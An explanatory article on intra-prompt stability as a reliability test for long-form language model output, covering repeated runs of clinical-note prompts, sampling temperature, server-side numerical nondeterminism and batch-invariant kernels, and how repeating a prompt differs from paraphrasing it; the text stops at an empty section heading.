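# Intra-prompt stability as a reliability test for long-form text from language models

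## What does repeating one prompt measure?

Intra-prompt stability is the degree to which a language model's outputs agree when someone runs the same prompt several times on the same material. Researchers measure it because a model often produces somewhat different text each time, and most users see only one output. The term comes from text annotation, which means attaching short labels to documents, such as marking a tweet as populist or not. Checking agreement between labels mostly means counting matches, which is easier than checking agreement between pages of prose.

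Clinical notes show the difficulty. In *Are LLMs reliable?*, Carandang, Araña and colleagues (2025) had each of twelve language models write ten clinical notes from each of 112 transcripts of role-played consultations, with identical instructions every time. In one transcript, a patient named Russell has had a sharp pain below the ribs on his right side for several days, and a scan has found a kidney stone. The doctor examines him, prescribes five milligrams of oxycodone every six to eight hours, orders urine tests and asks him to come back in one to two weeks.

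Running the prompt ten times produces ten notes about Russell. In a working clinic, the software would draft only one. A clinician would read and sign it, and nobody would see the other nine that the software could just as easily have produced. A repeated-run test lets someone check whether all ten notes contain the same dose.

### How one request gives many texts

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026) explain in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* that at each step the model assigns probabilities to the candidates for the next token, given the prompt and the text it has written so far. The software picks one candidate, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Suppose, with invented figures, that after the word "Patient" the model gives "reports"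 a probability of 0.5 and "presents" 0.3. If the software samples from these probabilities, about half the notes will continue with "reports" and three in ten with "presents". The chosen word becomes part of the context for every later choice, so a small early difference can lead to a paragraph with a different structure.

Temperature controls how much randomness enters the model's choice of each token. Lower values favour the most likely tokens more strongly, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely one. Ten runs of the same prompt at temperature 0 should therefore be identical, but they may differ because of the computing hardware and the software that serves the model.

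A *run* is one complete generation from a given prompt and input, started in a fresh context. If you ask for a second note in the same chat, the model also conditions on the first note and may copy it. For this reason, Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends independent sessions, and access through a programming interface rather than a chat website, where memory features and custom instructions can carry over between sessions. Lin also warns about research software that stores a reply and returns it whenever the same request is repeated. Ten copies of a stored reply would look like perfect stability, even though they all came from a single run.

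### Long texts, inputs and pairs

*Long-form generation* means producing a text of a paragraph or more, for which many wordings and selections of content can be acceptable. Many different notes would be acceptable in Russell's case. The prompt that Carandang and colleagues used lists headings and allows the model to use any or all of them. The list includes both separate "ASSESSMENT" and "PLAN" headings and a combined "ASSESSMENT AND PLAN", so two notes with different layouts can both follow the instructions. Russell's father also had kidney stones, which the expert who wrote the dataset's own note put under medical history but which could reasonably go under family history. The expert also left out that the pain moves down into the groin, which another clinician might well have kept.

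Other kinds of long text have the same property. *GEIS* (2026), a paper on generating long articles, notes that an article often has no single reference answer and that several outlines may be valid. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, find it hard to define what clearly separates a good long output from a bad one.

A difference between two runs isn't necessarily a fault. A label that flips from "populist" to "not populist" changes the data, but a doctor wouldn't care if the mention of the father's kidney stones moved from one heading to another. If "5 mg" became "15 mg", though, that one extra character would matter more than a complete rewording of everything else. Any stability test for long texts has to define which differences count, and string matching can't determine that.

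The bookkeeping is simpler. There is one fixed prompt. There are N *inputs*, an input being the material the prompt works on, such as one consultation transcript. Each input gets k runs. Since each of the k texts can pair with k − 1 others, and counting that way counts every pair twice, the number of pairs per input is

$$\binom{k}{2} = \frac{k(k-1)}{2}.$$

Ten runs give 45 pairs. With N = 112 and k = 10, Carandang and colleagues had 1,120 notes and 5,040 pairs for each model. Both notes in a pair come from the same input, because comparing Russell's note with another patient's would not measure stability.

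The percentage of pairs that agree can be misleading because each text appears in several pairs. If nine of Russell's ten notes agree and one differs, the odd note disagrees with the other nine, so 36 of the 45 pairs agree. That is 80% of the pairs, although 90% of the notes agree. If the notes split into two groups of five, only 20 pairs agree, or 44%.

### Reliability, validity and two borrowed analogies

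Reliability concerns whether a measurement repeats. Validity concerns whether it captures what it is supposed to capture. Psychology has a compact formula for the former, which *The questions on violence (FOV) tool for interpersonal violence inquiry* gives in the course of testing a healthcare questionnaire:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{true variance}}{\text{true variance} + \text{error variance}}.$$

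A value near 1 means that nearly all the differences between people's scores reflect real differences between them. Repeating the questionnaire helps estimate the error term, because if a person hasn't changed between the two occasions, any change in their score is error.

Lin argues that reliability should be tested first because an unreliable instrument can't be valid. A reliable instrument can still be invalid, though. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of what sixty language models do when a user pushes them, warns that high agreement shows that an instrument is stable, but not that it measures the right thing. For example, ten notes that all omit Russell's nausea agree perfectly on that point. Carandang and colleagues use "reliability" for both agreement among runs and closeness to an expert's note, which makes it easy to mistake a result about one for a result about the other.

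The repeated-run test borrows its logic from two older procedures. One comes from content analysis, where human coders sort texts or recordings into categories. Krippendorff, in *intercoder agreement with atlas.ti*, uses "stability" to mean how well one coder can repeat their own coding of the same documents, as distinct from whether different coders agree. *Reliability and Validity Assessment of the Observation of Human-Animal Interaction for Research* gives a typical example, in which coders in each of four studies recoded 26 to 30 videos two weeks after first coding them. Their agreement with their own earlier work, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.87 to 0.96 overall. It was lower for social communication, at 0.72 to 0.88. Even trained people using a fixed scheme don't repeat their coding perfectly. Barrie and colleagues apply the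 procedure to models by treating each run of a prompt as a rater, and call the resulting agreement figure a Prompt Stability Score.

The other procedure is test-retest reliability, in which the same person takes the same test twice. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, apply it to models that choose between a sure payoff and a gamble. They presented each choice 50 times and estimated the sure payoff at which a model is indifferent between the two. In a game whose gamble paid 20 units or nothing, the standard deviation of that estimate was 0.002 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.312 for Claude Opus 5. The analogy fits well here because a single number summarises each model's behaviour. No such number exists for a clinical note, so measuring the spread among ten notes requires comparing their texts.

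Both analogies are imperfect because rerunning a model differs from testing a person at two points in time. Human coders may remember their earlier labels and repeat them, and a gap of two weeks gives them time to forget. A model in a fresh context has no memory of its earlier run, so ten runs can take place within a minute without this problem. The test also measures something narrower than its human original. Lin points out that test-retest studies in people usually assess whether a trait lasts, whereas repeated runs of a model measure how much its responses to a given input vary. Waiting a week between runs adds nothing to that measurement unless the provider has changed the model in the meantime, in which case the runs come from different systems.

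A tired human coder becomes inconsistent or careless, but a model's runs may differ in other places and for other reasons. Barrie and colleagues include this caveat in their comparison of models to human coders. They add that a researcher can sometimes establish that a human coder is competent and then attribute any remaining disagreement to vague instructions or messy data. With a model, it is harder to rule out that it isn't good enough at the task. Low stability can therefore have several causes, and the thresholds for "good" agreement in human coding don't automatically apply to models.

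### Three comparisons that people confuse

A generated note can be compared with the output of another run, a reference text, or the source material. These comparisons measure different things, although the procedures look similar and studies often report the results together.

Comparing the outputs from repeated runs of the same prompt measures intra-prompt stability. This comparison needs only the outputs, so it is easy to do, but it can't detect an error that all the runs share.

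Comparing a run with a *reference text* measures how close it is to a text that someone, usually an expert, has written for the same input. Carandang and colleagues compare runs with the notes that came with their dataset and call the result correctness. They use the same automatic similarity score to compare runs with each other, so the two sets of percentages look alike but measure different things. "Correctness" is also a generous term, as Russell's reference note shows. Under the abdominal examination, the expert wrote that there were no masses, but the doctor never mentions masses in the transcript. A generated note that included the groin pain and left out masses would match the conversation more closely but be less similar to the reference.

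This is true of more than one note. Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, studied 45 rehabilitation sessions in which the therapists' notes contained about one word for every thirteen spoken. They split those notes into 862 separate claims and had five language models vote on whether the transcript supported each one. The majority found no support for 475 claims. Therapists see or measure much of what they write down, such as how a patient walks, and never say it aloud. The team then had models revise generated notes to restore missing content, which added 4,703 claims. The transcripts supported 75% of these, but precision against the therapists' notes fell, so whether the edits counted as an improvement depended on which reference was used.

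Comparing a run with its source material measures whether the text is faithful to that source. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) checked 565 notes from three commercial note-writing products against the consultation transcripts and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of them. This measure also depends on the instruction given to the reviewing model. Changing only that instruction, from strict to lenient, raised the share of suspected errors the model upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%. Because the study took one note per consultation from each product and template, the 31.3% rate can't show whether a second run would have repeated the same mistake.

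Researchers often call human evaluation the *gold standard*. The term covers both human judgement and human-made material that evaluators treat as the best available measure of quality or sameness. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* used both. Specialists wrote "Gold" notes for 97 patient visits, and two clinical experts then each scored the Gold note and the AI note for every visit, for a total of 388 scorings. Grading the specialists' notes as well is sensible because it avoids assuming that an expert's note is perfect.

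### Why one run is weak evidence

With k = 1, the formula gives zero pairs, so a single run can't show how much the next one would differ, however carefully an expert reads it. Suppose a model gets a particular patient's dose wrong in one run out of ten. A single test on that transcript will miss the problem nine times out of ten. If the same rate held across a thousand notes, about a hundred would contain a wrong dose.

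Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, measured the size of this effect in a deployed system that searches product documentation and writes an answer. They ran 739 questions ten times each. The system found the right page in at least one run for 69.4% of the questions and in all ten runs for 50.9%. For the 18.5% of questions where it succeeded in only some runs, a single test would have recorded a misleading pass or failure. Much of the variation came from the searching, which a model that works from a fixed transcript doesn't do. But they also found 185 cases in which two runs followed the same steps and still made directly contradictory factual claims.

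Scores averaged over many inputs still vary between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding systems ten times each on a benchmark of 500 software tasks. A single system's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, which is at least as large as many of the improvements that developers announce. Results on individual tasks varied much more than the overall scores. One system solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, but only 15.5% on all five of five attempts. Setting the temperature to 0 did not eliminate the variation.

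## Why do outputs differ when nothing in the request changes?

Outputs differ partly because the model chooses between tokens at random. Setting the temperature to 0 removes that randomness, but outputs can still vary because the server's arithmetic varies, the provider changes the model without announcing it or, in systems that search for documents, the search returns different results.

### Random choice between tokens

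For each candidate token *i*, a language model computes a score $z_i$, known as a logit. The software turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), a paper on following hosted models over time, gives as

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where T is the temperature. Dividing by a small T widens the gaps between the logits. The effect is the same as raising each probability at T = 1 to the power 1/T and then rescaling so that they add up to 1.

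In the earlier example, which uses invented figures, the word after "Patient" is "reports" with probability 0.5, "presents" with probability 0.3, and "has" with the remaining 0.2.

| Temperature | "reports" | "presents" | "has" | Chance that two runs pick the same word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 91.9% | 7.1% | 0.9% | 85% |
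| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The last column is the probability that both runs pick the same word, which is the sum of the squared probabilities. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the token with the highest logit.

This randomness is repeatable in principle, because the software's random number generator starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed produces the same draws. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, used seeds to reproduce 512 texts bit for bit at temperature 1, but only on a server whose arithmetic they had also held fixed. On an ordinary hosted service, a seed helps but doesn't guarantee identical replies. Microsoft warns in its documentation page *Reproducible output* that replies can vary even when the seed and the identifier of the server's configuration both match, and that requests allowing longer replies generally repeat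 less well. Anyone who wants to measure the variation from sampling should let the seed vary between runs, since ten runs with one seed would hide most of it.

### Rounding, and who else is using the server

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1234, rounds that to 1230, adds the second 4 and rounds to 1230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1238 and rounds to 1240. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives a more extreme example in which adding the same eight numbers in shuffled orders produced 102 different totals.

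Rounding can make outputs differ only if something changes the order of addition, because the same sum in the same order always gives the same result. The usual explanation is parallel execution. A graphics processor (GPU) divides a sum among many cores, the cores finish at unpredictable times, and the hardware adds their partial results in whatever order they arrive. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give roughly this explanation in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*.

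Thinking Machines Lab rejects that explanation for text generation. Its researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, with the work running in parallel, and got the same result to the last bit every time. Some operations add results in the order they arrive, but a language model normally uses none of them when it generates text.

Outputs can differ because the load on the server changes. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch. The small programs that carry out each operation, called kernels, adapt to the size of that batch. When the batch is large, each core can compute one request's sum from start to finish. A small batch would leave cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and then combines the parts. Each method gives the same result every time it runs, but the two methods round differently. Two identical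 requests sent a minute apart may therefore go through different arithmetic, and the user can't see how many other requests shared each batch.

The correction points to a practical remedy. Engineers can keep using parallel hardware, but they have to make each request's additions happen in the same order whatever the batch size. Kernels that do this are called "batch-invariant", although Xin and colleagues found that they aren't enough by themselves. The serving software also selects kernels partly based on the batch, and two kernels that compute the same sum can round it differently.

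### How a rounding error becomes a different word

Most rounding errors don't change the output. At temperature 0, an error matters only if it changes which token is most probable, which requires a near-tie. Yuan and colleagues recorded a run in which the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, with the same text up to that point, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model chose "have" instead.

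Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured these shifts in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They ran questions 50 times alongside varying sets of other requests, on four main models and four types of processor, and recorded the token probabilities up to the point where the texts split. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The softmax function explains this pattern. If two tokens compete and an error raises one token's logit by 0.1, its probability rises from 0.50 to 0.525, but from 0.99 to only 0.991. The shifts were similar in size across the models, including versions of one model ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. If one model's text varies more than another's, it therefore probably has more near-ties or writes longer replies, rather than having noisier arithmetic.

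Fu and colleagues expect the noise to matter at temperatures above 0 too, because it changes the probabilities the software samples from. The effect is probably small for repeated runs without a fixed seed. If the probability of "reports" varies between 0.49 and 0.51 and averages 0.50, two runs will pick the same word about as often as if it had stayed at 0.50.

More precise arithmetic makes flips rarer. Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature 0 under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, more than 90% of one reasoning model's answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged at some point. With 32-bit numbers the figure was 2.2%, but full 32-bit arithmetic takes twice the memory and time. Fu and colleagues saw more variation in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues saw more in smaller ones. They weren't varying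 the same thing, since Fu's team changed the other requests in the batch and Yuan's changed the number of GPUs. People using a hosted model can't choose the batch, so neither finding helps them.

### A thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights, at temperature 0. Each reply was 1,000 tokens long. There were 80 different texts among the replies, and the most common appeared 78 times. Each reply therefore matched at most 77 of the other 999, so fewer than 8% of the pairs were identical.

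The first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth, were the same in all 1,000 replies. At the 103rd token, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the researchers switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical. This is strong evidence for the batch explanation, at least on that system, because the kernels were what changed.

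The corrected kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with standard software and 55 seconds with the corrected kernels. An improved version of one kernel cut the time to 42 seconds.

Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer the remedy as an option, documented in *Batch Invariance* and *Deterministic Inference* respectively. Everyday services have been slow to adopt it. *LLM-42* (2026), a paper on a rival method, found that a single request needing repeatable output could cut throughput for its whole batch by 56%, and suggested that this may be why providers mostly keep such modes for debugging and verification. The slowdown is shrinking, though. *BlockLock* (2026) fixed the shape of the batch instead of the kernels and added only 5.4% to 6.9% to the running time. Xin and colleagues fixed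 the choice of kernel, which added 4% to 17% to the time per token, whereas the built-in modes took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long as standard software. People who run their own models can now get exact repetition with a fairly small slowdown, but those who rent one still depend on the provider, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, notes that hosted services offer no such guarantee.

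### Changes behind the same name

A provider can also replace the model, or the software that runs it, without changing the model's name. Users can't easily distinguish this from ordinary variation. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of 30 flawed problems in three runs, but only 12 in a later collection. Two other models changed little between the same collections, from 7 to 9 and from 28 to 27. The provider may have changed Opus 5, or its runs may vary more than the first three suggested, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

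The practical defence is to keep runs close together in time. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with incomplete information, compared methods by running them on the same day, with a frozen version of the model wherever the provider offered one.

Outputs from systems that search the web can also vary because the documents they read change. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of AI search, notes that setting the temperature to 0 does not keep the search index or the retrieval constant. It cites measurements of four search systems over 45 days, in which the sources from one day and another had an overlap of about 0.34 to 0.42. Overlap is the number of shared sources divided by the number of distinct sources in both lists, so two answers with ten sources each would share five or six. Repetitions within a single day overlapped about as little, which suggests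 that much of the variation was not caused by changes to the web. Over two months, Google's AI Overviews kept 18% of their pages, compared with 45% for its ordinary results.

For systems that search for sources before writing, including those that write research reports, a tester has to decide whether the search results count as part of the input. Giving every run the same saved results isolates the variation in the writing, while letting each run do its own search measures the variation a user would see.

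### How often outputs differ at temperature 0

*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) reports an early systematic measurement of how much outputs differ when the request stays the same. It covers five models that are now old: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and Mixtral 8x7B. At temperature 0 and with a fixed seed, each model answered eight multiple-choice tasks of 100 to 282 questions, ten times with worked examples in the prompt and ten times without.

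They defined two total agreement rates. The raw rate is the percentage of questions for which all ten replies are identical character for character. The parsed rate requires only that all ten replies choose the same option, so "The answer is a)" agrees with "a) is the answer". These are some of the results for GPT-4o, with worked examples:

| Task | All ten answers agree | All ten texts identical |
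|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 99.6% | 46.0% |
| Humorous changes to names | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| Professional accounting | 66.7% | 4.6% |
| College mathematics | 50.0% | 0.0% |

On the task about humorous names, none of the 250 questions produced ten identical texts, but the chosen option almost always stayed the same. In college mathematics, the chosen option changed for half the questions. Mixtral did worst there, choosing the same option in all ten replies for only 7% of questions. The rates for identical texts and identical options are both strict, because a single different reply out of ten counts the question as a disagreement. They will therefore be lower than the percentage of agreeing pairs among the same replies.

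Accuracy also varied, with a model's best and worst runs differing by 5 to 15 percentage points on some tasks. Atil and colleagues also report a 72-point gap for Mixtral in college mathematics, but no run scored that high or that low. The gap is between two hypothetical runs, one with a correct answer wherever any of the ten runs gave one, and the other with a wrong answer wherever any run gave one.

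Longer replies had lower agreement on both measures. Length may not be the only reason, since hard questions tend to produce more working and the models were also less accurate where they wrote more. The researchers could only speculate about the cause because they didn't control the services. When they ran the smaller Llama model on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its output was identical every time, which fits the later explanation from Thinking Machines Lab.

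Outputs still vary in newer models, and being newer or larger evidently doesn't make a model more repeatable. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, Jacopin (2026) had models write the same piece of software up to 50 times at temperature 0. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated themselves exactly. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 30% to 64% of runs, depending on the task, and Mistral Medium produced 50 different texts in 50 runs.

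Agreement on conclusions is higher, but far from complete. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave three recent models the same financial data three times each and recorded whether they found evidence of predictable returns. All three runs reached the same conclusion for 70% to 85% of the datasets, depending on the model and the data. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports scores that can look more reassuring, 0.932 for GPT-5 and 0.968 for Gemini 3 Flash, but these measure closeness of meaning, not the percentage of runs that agree.

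### Why long texts almost never match

Suppose that two runs have a probability of 0.001 of diverging at each token, as long as they have matched so far. The probability that they differ somewhere in a text of n tokens is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n.$$

For 50 tokens this comes to about 5%, and for 1,000 tokens to about 63%, because each additional token is another chance for a rounding error to change the output. A clinical note has hundreds of these chances, while a one-word label has very few.

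Real texts diverge at an uneven rate. In the Feynman test, the outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then about 1.6% of the pairs split at a single point. Outputs diverge at near-ties between possible next tokens, which tend to occur where several continuations would work equally well.

Outputs can differ in wording without differing in meaning. Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of Feynman's birthplace are true. Xin and colleagues gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to two models at temperature 0 and changed only how many problems the server handled at once. The text changed for 790 problems with one model and 484 with the other, but the final answer changed for only 33 and 16 of those, or about 4% and 3%. A clinical note has no single final answer to check, so these percentages don't directly apply to one.

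Jacopin's programs show that checking for identical text reveals little about whether code works. In one task, Opus 4.6 produced six versions of the code in ten runs. They differed in details such as variable names and comments, but all passed the 28 tests. Mistral Medium produced 50 different versions for the same task, and 19 of them didn't compile. Counting identical texts would penalise both models, although only Mistral Medium had a problem that a user would notice.

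### Temperature 0 or the deployed setting?

A tester can't always set the temperature to 0. Claude Sonnet 5 no longer accepts a temperature, and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, silently ignores any value a user sends for it, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) ran a study of clinical notes at temperature 0, except for Claude Opus 4.8, which didn't take the setting on the service they used. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which set models an economics exam, reports that requests to OpenAI's reasoning models went through without an error, but the temperature had no effect. Testers may not know the default settings either. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) had to record them as unknown for every service it tested, because the providers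 don't disclose them.

Where both settings are available, runs at temperature 0 show how much the output varies when the software isn't sampling, which is useful for finding faults in a system or checking whether someone else can reproduce a result. They can't replace runs at the deployed setting, which show how much the texts that users receive will vary. Suppose that, for the oxycodone dose in Russell's note, the model gives a probability of 0.6 to "5 mg", which is correct, and 0.4 to "15 mg". At temperature 0, all ten notes will have the correct dose, barring a numerical accident. At temperature 1, about four in ten will have the wrong one. If the two probabilities were swapped, all ten notes at temperature 0 would have the same wrong dose.

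Average scores can hide this difference. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, found that the mean scores of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash at temperature 0 and at the default setting were within 0.02 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. However, two settings with the same average can have very different spreads. Changing the temperature can also shift the average itself. *GYROval* cites Miller's warning that temperature 0 can bias an estimate of a model's performance, with a true/false example in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 moves the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4.

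Making a server's computations repeat bit for bit would remove the variation at temperature 0 and, with fixed seeds, the variation from sampling too. It wouldn't show that the repeated text is good. SGLang's deterministic mode and the system that Xin and colleagues built each return the same text every time, but they use different kernels, so their texts can differ from each other. Their accuracy on the mathematics problems differed by about half a percentage point at most, which is within the margin of error. When two continuations are nearly tied, the choice of kernel can decide which one every user sees, regardless of which is better.

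## How does repeating a prompt differ from rewording it?

A developer who wants notes like Russell's could ask a model to "write a clinical note from this consultation" or to "turn this consultation into a clinical note", and the choice between them is close to arbitrary. *Inter-prompt stability* is the degree to which outputs agree when someone rewords the prompt without changing its meaning. Repeating one prompt can't measure this because the wording stays the same. If notes from one prompt reliably include the family history and notes from the other reliably omit it, both prompts have high intra-prompt stability.

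Researchers in other fields make the same distinction under other names. Lin matches repeated runs with test-retest reliability and equivalent prompts with parallel forms, which are different versions of a test that should give a person the same score. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, which concerns language models in medicine, uses "repeatability" for agreement under identical conditions and "reproducibility" for agreement under different conditions chosen in advance. These conditions can differ in users or experimental set-up as well as wording.

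### Runs and paraphrases as raters

Barrie and colleagues' Prompt Stability Score has two versions. The intra-prompt score treats each run of one prompt as a rater, and the inter-prompt score treats each paraphrase of the prompt as a rater. Both measure how well the raters agree on labels for the same items.

The measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement you would expect if someone had dealt out the same labels at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement no better than chance gives about 0, and anything worse than chance gives a negative number.

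Suppose two runs label ten tweets as populist or not. Both runs choose "not populist" for eight tweets and "populist" for one, and they disagree about the last one, so $D_o$ is 0.1. Of the 20 labels, 17 are "not populist" and 3 are "populist". If you drew two of those labels at random, the chance of getting one of each would be

$$D_e = \frac{2 \times 17 \times 3}{20 \times 19} = 0.268,$$

which makes alpha 1 − 0.1/0.268, or 0.63. The runs agree on 90% of the tweets, but two raters who nearly always answer "not populist" would agree often anyway.

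If the tweets divide more evenly, with five labeled "not populist" in both runs, four labeled "populist" in both and one labeled differently, the runs still agree on 90%, but alpha rises to 0.81. Two tasks can therefore have the same number of flipped labels but quite different alphas. If every label is the same, $D_e$ is zero and alpha is undefined, even though the runs agree perfectly.

With more than two raters, the calculation covers every pair. With numerical labels, larger differences count for more. Barrie and colleagues squared the differences on a ten-point scale of political ideology, so a disagreement between 6 and 7 counts as 1, and a disagreement between 2 and 9 counts as 49. Using alpha on clinical notes would require a comparable measure of the distance between two whole texts.

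### Twelve labelling tasks

Barrie and colleagues tested the procedure on six datasets: tweets by US senators, British party manifestos, New York Times articles, tweets about US politics, answers to a British election survey, and profiles of American voters. Each dataset had two tasks, usually an easier and a harder one. With the senators' tweets, for example, the model had to identify the author's party in one task and populist language in the other. They mainly used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 0.1, with up to 500 items per task.

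For the intra-prompt score, the researchers ran one fixed prompt 30 times, which gives up to 15,000 labels per task. For the inter-prompt score, a separate model, PEGASUS, paraphrased the prompt. PEGASUS's temperature, which is separate from the labeling model's, controls how far the paraphrases stray from the original. The researchers generated ten paraphrases at each of 25 PEGASUS temperatures, from 0.1 to 5.0. They kept the output format instruction, such as "0" for left-wing and "1" for right-wing, the same throughout. The experiment produced about 3.1 million labels and cost roughly $158.

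On most tasks, the model gave consistent answers when the same prompt was repeated. The clearest exception was guessing how a person voted from a short profile that left out their party and ideology. Rewording the prompt made answers less consistent. In seven of the twelve tasks, alpha fell below 0.8 or varied widely while the paraphrases were still fairly close to the original. The 0.8 figure is a rule of thumb from human coding, and Barrie and colleagues don't treat it as a pass mark.

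The "most important issue" task shows that a low score can be very misleading. People in the British survey had written what they considered the most important issue facing the country. The model had to sort their answers into six categories, or twelve in the harder version, by replying with a code number, such as 48 for coronavirus, 15 for Europe or 32 for living costs. Its classifications agreed well when the same prompt was repeated, but not when the prompt was paraphrased, even mildly.

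Much of this instability came from the model's failure to follow the output format rather than from sensitivity to the prompt's wording. Many of the replies weren't valid codes. When Barrie and colleagues removed these and kept an equal number of valid replies from each run or paraphrase, agreement rose sharply. The same filter did little to improve agreement on the short voter profiles, probably because they contain too little information to predict a vote.

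A filtered score describes only the valid replies, but anyone who used one of the bad paraphrases would have to deal with the invalid ones too. It makes sense to report both the share of valid replies and the agreement among them.

GPT-3.5 is also an old model. When Barrie and colleagues repeated the rewording test with GPT-4o mini on the four tasks that were least stable after filtering, agreement improved on all but the short voter profiles. But a more recent example suggests that the gap between repeating and rewording remains. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a model assigned two sets of labels at temperature 0. Reruns of the same prompt agreed with a kappa of 0.90 to 0.95, while an equivalent rewrite agreed with the original at only 0.68 for one set and 0.72 for the other.

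### When is a paraphrase still the same request?

A model that answers two paraphrases differently is at fault only if the paraphrases mean the same thing. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, wrote 550 prompts by hand, varying one grammatical feature at a time. Changing "may" to "might" lowered one model's average accuracy on film reviews from 82% to 66%. However, one of their prompts was "May you find this movie review positive?", which reads more like a wish than a question. The model was sensitive to wording, but the prompts may not have been equivalent.

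Automatic paraphrases can drift too, especially at high paraphraser temperatures. Barrie and colleagues therefore treat low temperatures as the real test and high ones as a stress test. A prompt is fragile if agreement falls while the paraphrases are still close to the original. If agreement falls only once they are garbled, the result just shows that garbled instructions work badly. Their software prints all the paraphrases so that researchers can check them. They also see an advantage in automatic paraphrases, because researchers who write their own can keep only the ones that give good results.

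Asking a model to improve a prompt is riskier still. In *PromptResponse*, Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026) had GPT-4o attempt 164 programming problems ten times each, using several versions of the instructions. For one version, a small model from Mistral rewrote the descriptions to make them clearer. GPT-4o failed all ten attempts on 18.3% of the rewritten problems, compared with 3.7% of the originals. Bad luck can't easily explain ten failures out of ten, so the rewriting probably lost or distorted something that the solutions needed.

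Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, offers a stricter rule for prompts that ask a model to grade texts. Researchers should settle the grading criteria first, then vary only features that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the criteria or the role the prompt assigns the model. Two experts should confirm that the versions are equivalent before anyone collects data. A version that adds a criterion is a different instrument, while near-identical versions make a prompt look more robust than it is. By this rule, "write a clinical note" and "write a brief clinical note" are not paraphrases, because "brief" may lead the model to leave things out.

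Even careful researchers can accidentally change a prompt's meaning when they reword it. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tests language models that judge other models' outputs. The researchers withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark, partly because one prompt had reversed the meaning of the two answers, which inflated the disagreement for every model. The new version automatically checks that both prompts in a pair allow the same answers, give those answers the same meaning, stick to the task's vocabulary and aren't near-duplicates. The researchers acknowledge that these checks don't prove that two prompts call for the same judgement.

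Small shifts in emphasis are the hardest to rule out when rewording a prompt. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models picked out genes from a table of experimental results. A prompt could produce very stable lists from run to run, while a similar prompt produced a different list. But one prompt emphasised statistical significance and the other the size of the effect, so the models may just have been following the instructions. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to describe a creature from another planet. To avoid shifting the emphasis, its paraphrases leave out "extraterrestrial", which would invite stranger creatures, and "animal", which would narrow the choice.

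Label names can also carry meaning. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* replaced its label names with neutral codes and kept the definitions word for word the same. Kappa fell to 0.57 and 0.55, so the model had evidently been relying on the names as well as the definitions.

### Separating wording from run-to-run variation

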